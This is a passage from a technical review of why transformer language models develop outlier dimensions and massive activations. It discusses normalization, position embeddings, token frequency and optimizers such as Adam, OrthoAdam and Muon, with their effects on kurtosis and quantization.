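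The two studies conflict over DynamicTanh. It performed as well as RMSNorm in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, but in Qiu, Huang and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model it raised the loss by 0.252, and so perplexity by about 29%. The learning rates, which set the size of the training steps, may explain the difference. Sun, Canziani and colleagues used a peak rate of 0.0003. Qiu, Huang and colleagues used 0.0043 for their baseline, but DynamicTanh trained successfully only at 0.0005, so the two designs they compared also differed in learning rate. Normalization, and perhaps the outliers that work with it, may be needed mainly for training at high rates. Training both designs at the same low rate would test this. Qiu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why models need rescaling.

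Their experiments are also the most informative about outlier dimensions. In a model with 24.6 billion parameters, gated attention suppressed massive activations but left dimension 304 large for every token. The persistent outlier disappeared when the researchers added a learned scale for each dimension before RMSNorm, so that a weight could replace the large activation. A gate after RMSNorm also greatly reduced the outlier, and raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.71 to 54.79. The models with linear attention, which has no softmax, still had outlier dimensions but no massive activations. Outlier dimensions therefore seem to come more from normalization than from the way softmax distributes attention.

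If outlier dimensions mainly rescale the hidden state, larger outliers could make attention less sharp. A larger outlier shrinks the rest of the normalized hidden state, and with it the token's query and key. If both the query and the keys shrink to 0.45 times their usual length, the differences between logits shrink to about a fifth, and attention becomes flatter. Larger weights could compensate if the outlier were equally large for every token, so only its variation between tokens would matter. Qiu, Huang and colleagues did not measure whether attention is less sharp for tokens with larger outliers.

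## Why do outlier dimensions form during training?

Outlier dimensions remain in models whose attention needs no sink, so they must have a separate cause. An explanation has to cover both why some direction in the hidden states becomes so large and why it lies along a single coordinate instead of running across hundreds of them. Researchers can explain the alignment with a single coordinate fairly well. Adam, the usual optimizer, adjusts each weight separately, and normalization gains act on each dimension separately, so both favor single coordinates. Without these two effects, models of up to 1.4 billion parameters developed almost no outlier dimensions. It is less clear why the direction becomes so large. Token frequency, position and growing similarity between tokens may each contribute, while the learning rate and weight decay influence how far the values grow.

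### When they appear

Kovaleva and colleagues trained a BERT-medium model (8 layers, 512 dimensions) and saved it every 2,000 steps. The LayerNorm gains and biases began to move away from their starting values after about 50,000 steps. By the end of training, one dimension, 417, was an outlier in both its gain and its bias.

The training loss began to fall at about the same step that the outliers appeared. Puccetti and colleagues point out that the warm-up period, in which the learning rate is still rising, also ended around then. We therefore cannot tell from this run whether outliers help the model learn, learning produces outliers, or both start once the weight updates are large enough.

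Puccetti and colleagues followed one of the MultiBERTs for 2 million steps. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on MNLI and then removed its outlier dimensions, 218 and 674. Removing dimension 218 clearly lowered accuracy from step 80,000 on, but removing 674 alone did not yet lower it at that point. The drop in accuracy grew until about step 1 million, when the intact model reached 83.5%. After that, the drop varied from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the intact model improved by only about one point over the second million steps.

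Massive activations also develop gradually. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano (2025) fitted their growth in the Pythia models with a five-parameter formula that depends on the model's design. The formula can predict when large values will appear, but it doesn't explain them. Growth is not always steady. He et al. found that the kurtosis of ordinary pre-norm models can peak during training and then fall.

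### Position embeddings

Luo and colleagues found that the outliers of BERT and RoBERTa are already present in the position embeddings that these models add to their input. In BERT, dimension 557 has the smallest value in the embedding of the first position. In RoBERTa, dimension 588 has the largest value in 99.8% of the position embeddings from the fourth onward. Luo and colleagues propose that LayerNorm preserves these values through large gains or biases in the same dimensions, and that the residual connections carry them to higher layers.

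This account fits RoBERTa better than BERT. In BERT, only the first position's embedding has the outlier, yet nearly every token has it after the first LayerNorm. LayerNorm's gain cannot have copied the outlier from the first position to the other tokens, because it only scales the value each token already has in that dimension.

Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier at each layer to predict a token's position from its hidden state. They measured a dimension's contribution as the magnitude of its value times its weight, and the outlier dimensions contributed most. But the classifier had no bias term, so a dimension with nearly the same large value for every token could serve as one. It would then contribute a great deal without containing any information about position.

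Their strongest evidence comes from training two RoBERTa-base models from scratch, one with position embeddings and one without. The model without them had no outliers, but its perplexity was 354.0, compared with 4.3 for the other model, because RoBERTa has no other source of information about word order. The outliers may have been missing because the model had no position information, or because it had learned so little overall.

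A model with a causal mask allows a fairer test because it can infer word order from the mask alone. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained small GPT-2 models with and without position embeddings. Without the embeddings, perplexity was 27.4 instead of 26.9, and kurtosis was 283 instead of 264. Outliers can therefore form without position embeddings, although the embeddings may still determine which dimensions become outliers in BERT and RoBERTa.

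### Token frequency

Puccetti and colleagues propose that outliers come from the uneven frequencies of words. For each layer of BERT, they correlated the magnitude of a token's value in dimensions 308 and 381 with how often the token occurs in text similar to BERT's training data. For dimension 381, the correlation was close to zero in the first and last layers and high in the middle. Without the special tokens, it peaked in layers 4 to 6, the same layers where removing the dimension does the most damage.

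Frequency does not explain dimension 308 as well. Its correlation with frequency was strong in the early layers but weak in the final ones, where removing it most affects the prediction of masked tokens. RoBERTa has the same two kinds of outlier, with dimension 588 behaving like 381 and dimension 77 like 308. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that both frequency and position may be involved.

One study tested for a causal effect by training three BERT-medium models from the same initial weights on differently prepared text, then measuring their accuracy on MNLI with and without each outlier dimension.

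| Training text | Intact | Most damaging outlier removed | Other outlier removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6 | 66.9 (dimension 378) | 78.8 (dimension 281) |
| [SEP] only at the end of each 256-token sequence | 79.2 | 47.4 (dimension 378) | – |
| [SEP] after every sentence, with many frequent tokens replaced by rare ones | 76.8 | 74.4 (dimension 362) | 75.8 (dimension 353) |

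The second model saw only about a tenth as many [SEP] tokens as the first, but removing its outlier reduced performance by 31.8 points, compared with 12.7 for the first. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the outlier existed because [SEP] is so common. Puccetti and colleagues suggest that a model with a single outlier relies on it more heavily.

The third model's result supports the frequency account, because flattening the word distribution reduced the damage to 2.4 points. But this model also performed worst when intact, and Puccetti and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why its outliers matter less. Replacing words at random also destroys sentence structure, not only word frequencies. The experiment used one run per text, so it can't show how much the damage would vary by chance. A better test would change the frequencies while keeping the sentences meaningful, and would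 report both how large the outlier values are and how much the model's performance depends on them.

Puccetti and colleagues attribute the lack of outliers in their protein and speech models to vocabularies of only 30 to 40 units. But their Vision Transformer has candidate outliers and no vocabulary of words, which is evidence against that explanation.

Word frequency could still explain why training produces a large shared direction. The last-layer outliers that Macocco and colleagues studied raise the scores of common words in every context. In a model whose output layer has no bias, a vector shared by all final hidden states is a simple way to do this. But a vector in any direction could have this effect, so word frequency does not explain why the shared vector lies on a few coordinates.

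### A shared direction and its coordinates

He and colleagues derived an equation that separates the two questions. Take $n$ hidden states $x_t$ with $d$ dimensions, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. With the kurtosis defined earlier, which compares the sizes of the dimensions,

$$n^2 d \cdot \text{Kurt} \;+\; \sum_{j \neq k}\Big(\sum_t x_{tj}\,x_{tk}\Big)^2 \;=\; \sum_{t,u} (x_t \cdot x_u)^2$$

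The right side contains only dot products between tokens, so it stays the same if we rotate all the hidden states. It is large when the tokens point in similar directions. The left side splits this total between the kurtosis and a term for products of different dimensions, so a rotation can increase one only by decreasing the other.

If all hidden states have the same length, the equation implies that the kurtosis is at most $d$ times the average squared cosine between tokens. The two earlier examples of drift had the same average cosine, 0.54. With one dimension fixed at 30, the kurtosis is about 224, nearly the maximum. With the drift spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, it is 1. Similarity between tokens therefore limits how strong the outliers can be, and the direction of the drift determines how close the kurtosis comes to that limit.

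In a pre-norm model with 1.2 billion parameters, kurtosis and the average similarity between tokens rose and fell together during training. In the layer with the most extreme outliers, kurtosis peaked above 1,000 when similarity peaked above 0.8. Multiplying each block's output by a factor below 1 before adding it to the residual stream kept the tokens more distinct and made the outliers smaller. He and colleagues note that this argument is not rigorous, because a rise in similarity can increase the other term instead of the kurtosis.

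### What lets the values grow

The learning rate strongly affects outliers. He and colleagues found that lowering the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced the kurtosis without slowing training. When they trained a 125-million-parameter OPT model without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the average kurtosis rose from 25.6 to 46.7. It rose to 61.4 when they also raised the learning rate.

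In the 7-billion-parameter experiments by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, weight decay had an even larger effect on massive activations:

| Training setting | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| A quarter of the peak learning rate | 11.8 | 18.6% | 1,447 |
| Twice the peak learning rate | 10.0 | 51.5% | 3,773 |
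| Four times the peak learning rate | 10.2 | 39.2% | 2,723 |

Without weight decay, the largest activation more than tripled, but fewer heads had an attention sink. RMSNorm removes most of a spike's further growth from the input to later blocks, so weight decay is one of the few things that still counteract that growth.

Normalization also affects the size of outliers apart from the effect of its gains. He and colleagues designed a block that omits the usual normalization and instead normalizes queries and keys to limit the attention logits. In a 7-billion-parameter model with this block, trained with AdamW (a version of Adam with weight decay), the kurtosis stayed below 10, compared with more than 600 in an ordinary pre-norm model. The two models had similar losses, although they were trained on only 6 billion tokens.

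None of these factors favors a particular coordinate. Weight decay shrinks all weights in proportion, the learning rate multiplies every step equally, and RMSNorm without gains scales a vector based only on its length. These factors can make activations large along a direction, but something else must align that direction with a coordinate axis.

### Why Adam can favor single coordinates

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by the gradient times a learning rate $\eta$. Adam instead keeps two running averages for each weight, $m$ for the gradient and $v$ for its square, and updates the weight $\theta$ as follows:

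$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a very small number. A weight whose gradient is small but always has the same sign therefore moves as fast as one with a large steady gradient.

Suppose one weight has a gradient of 0.1 at every step, and another has a gradient that jumps between 1 and −1. SGD moves the first weight by $0.1\eta$ per step. Adam divides its gradient by $\sqrt{v} = 0.1$ and moves it by $\eta$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two weights, and both have an average gradient of 0.07 and a root mean square of 0.71. Adam then moves each coordinate by about $0.1\eta$ per step on average, which adds up to $0.14\eta$ in the direction of the first weight. SGD still moves by $0.1\eta$ in that direction.

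In this example, Adam moves seven times faster in a direction that aligns with a low-noise coordinate. This advantage disappears if all coordinates are equally noisy. The example shows how Adam can favor single axes, but it does not prove that outliers arise this way in a full model. He et al. leave a mathematical theory to future work.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, were the first to suspect that the Adam optimizer causes outlier dimensions, after ruling out other explanations in a 200-million-parameter model. They measured the kurtosis of the values within each token's hidden state. It was far above 3, the value for a normal distribution and the value we would expect if the model had no preferred coordinates.

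Replacing LayerNorm with an RMSNorm that has one gain for all dimensions did not remove the outliers. Rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors do not make the model depend on particular coordinates.

Elhage and colleagues next trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. When all blocks shared one rotation, the kurtosis in the residual stream was about 3, but the vectors had heavy tails again after the model rotated them for use in a block. The outliers were therefore aligned with the coordinates of the weight matrices, which are the coordinates in which Adam works. When every block had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared. Both models predicted text about as well as the original, so a Transformer does not need its large values to lie on single coordinates. They blamed Adam only provisionally, because they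 had not tried another optimizer. Caples and Neuhaus took up that question in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*. They note that rotating the weights, training and rotating back gives the same model as training without the rotation if the optimizer is SGD, but a different one if it is Adam.

### Other optimizers

Kaul and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters using different optimizers, including their own OrthoAdam. OrthoAdam applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, computes Adam's step from the rotated gradient, and rotates the step back. All the models in the table use a softmax with an extra 1 in the denominator, which removes the need for an attention sink.

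| Optimizer | RMSNorm gains | Perplexity | Kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One per dimension | 26.6 | 230.4 | 628.6 |
| Adam | Single | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp (Adam without the average $m$) | Single | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | Single | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD | Single | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |
| OrthoAdam | Single | 26.8 | 3.0 | 43.5 |
| OrthoAdam | One per dimension | 26.7 | 380.9 | 737.2 |

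The two SGD models trained for eight times as many steps as the Adam model. SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam and still produced almost no outliers, so poor training does not explain their absence. OrthoAdam is a better comparison than SGD because it differs from Adam only in the coordinates it uses.

In the last row, the outliers returned even under OrthoAdam when each dimension had its own gain, so the optimizer is not the only source of preferred coordinates. This is probably because a gain also scales the gradients of the weights that read its dimension, so training treats the dimensions unequally. Adam and separate gains are each enough to produce outliers, which explains why Elhage and colleagues saw no improvement when they changed only the normalization.

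Kaul and colleagues conclude that outliers and attention to the first token are unrelated problems. Their GPT-2 results mostly support this, but their Llama results show that the two are not independent in every architecture. In GPT-2, OrthoAdam with the ordinary softmax lowered the kurtosis from 141.5 to 20.2 at tokens after the first, but only from 514.9 to 446.4 at the first token. Changing only the softmax lowered it mainly at the first token. In a Llama model of the same size, OrthoAdam alone had no effect on the later tokens (170.0 against 169.5), while both changes together lowered their kurtosis to 6.9.

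He et al. found a similar effect with SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates learned during training. In the OPT model, SOAP lowered the average kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. Raising Adam's $\epsilon$, which makes its steps depend less on each weight's own gradients, lowered the kurtosis only to 43.6.

Low kurtosis does not necessarily mean that the large direction is gone. The direction could be as large as before but spread across many coordinates, as in the residual stream of Elhage and colleagues' model with a shared rotation. Measuring the average cosine similarity between tokens would distinguish the two cases.

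The coordinates of ordinary models also seem to matter beyond the outliers. de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, matched single dimensions between a small Pythia model and other language models by how similarly they respond to 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference is small, but the original coordinates gave the higher correlation in all 12 comparisons. Outliers might cause part of the difference, because a rotation mixes a dimension with very high variance into all the others.

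### Training without outliers

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied these findings to a model with 1.4 billion parameters in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, and replaced Adam with Muon for most weights. Muon decomposes the averaged gradient of a weight matrix into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ contain its main directions and $\Sigma$ their strengths, and takes a step along $UV^\top$. The step therefore has equal strength in all these directions, and rotating the gradient rotates the step with it.

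They also used a single gain in each RMSNorm. They still trained the token embeddings with Adam, for speed, so they added a learned matrix after the embeddings to spread any outliers over many dimensions. The table shows models trained on 100 billion tokens. Excess kurtosis is the kurtosis minus 3, so it is 0 for a normal distribution.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
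| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 |
| Muon for all matrices | 361.35 | 11.7 |
| Muon with the single gain and the extra matrices | 0.04 | 11.2 |

Muon alone barely helped, which agrees with the OrthoAdam result for separate gains. Adding only one of the other two changes to Muon left the excess kurtosis at 66.69 or 703.23, depending on which was added, so the full effect required all three. With 4-bit weights and activations, the full method averaged 37.5 across ten benchmarks, compared with 26.8 for the Adam model. A longer run on 1 trillion tokens also produced no outliers.

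This model still had attention sinks, although it had neither outlier dimensions nor massive activations. Park and colleagues conclude that sinks do not inherently cause outliers. It is unclear why their model had no massive activations with an ordinary softmax, while OrthoAdam left the first token's kurtosis high.

Some developers of large models have since moved from Adam to Muon for other reasons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 among the models trained with Muon, and *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that the 1-trillion-parameter Kimi K2 was trained with a variant of it. Developers typically keep Adam for embeddings and biases. If these models also have a separate gain for each dimension, the results of Park and colleagues suggest that they will still develop outlier dimensions.
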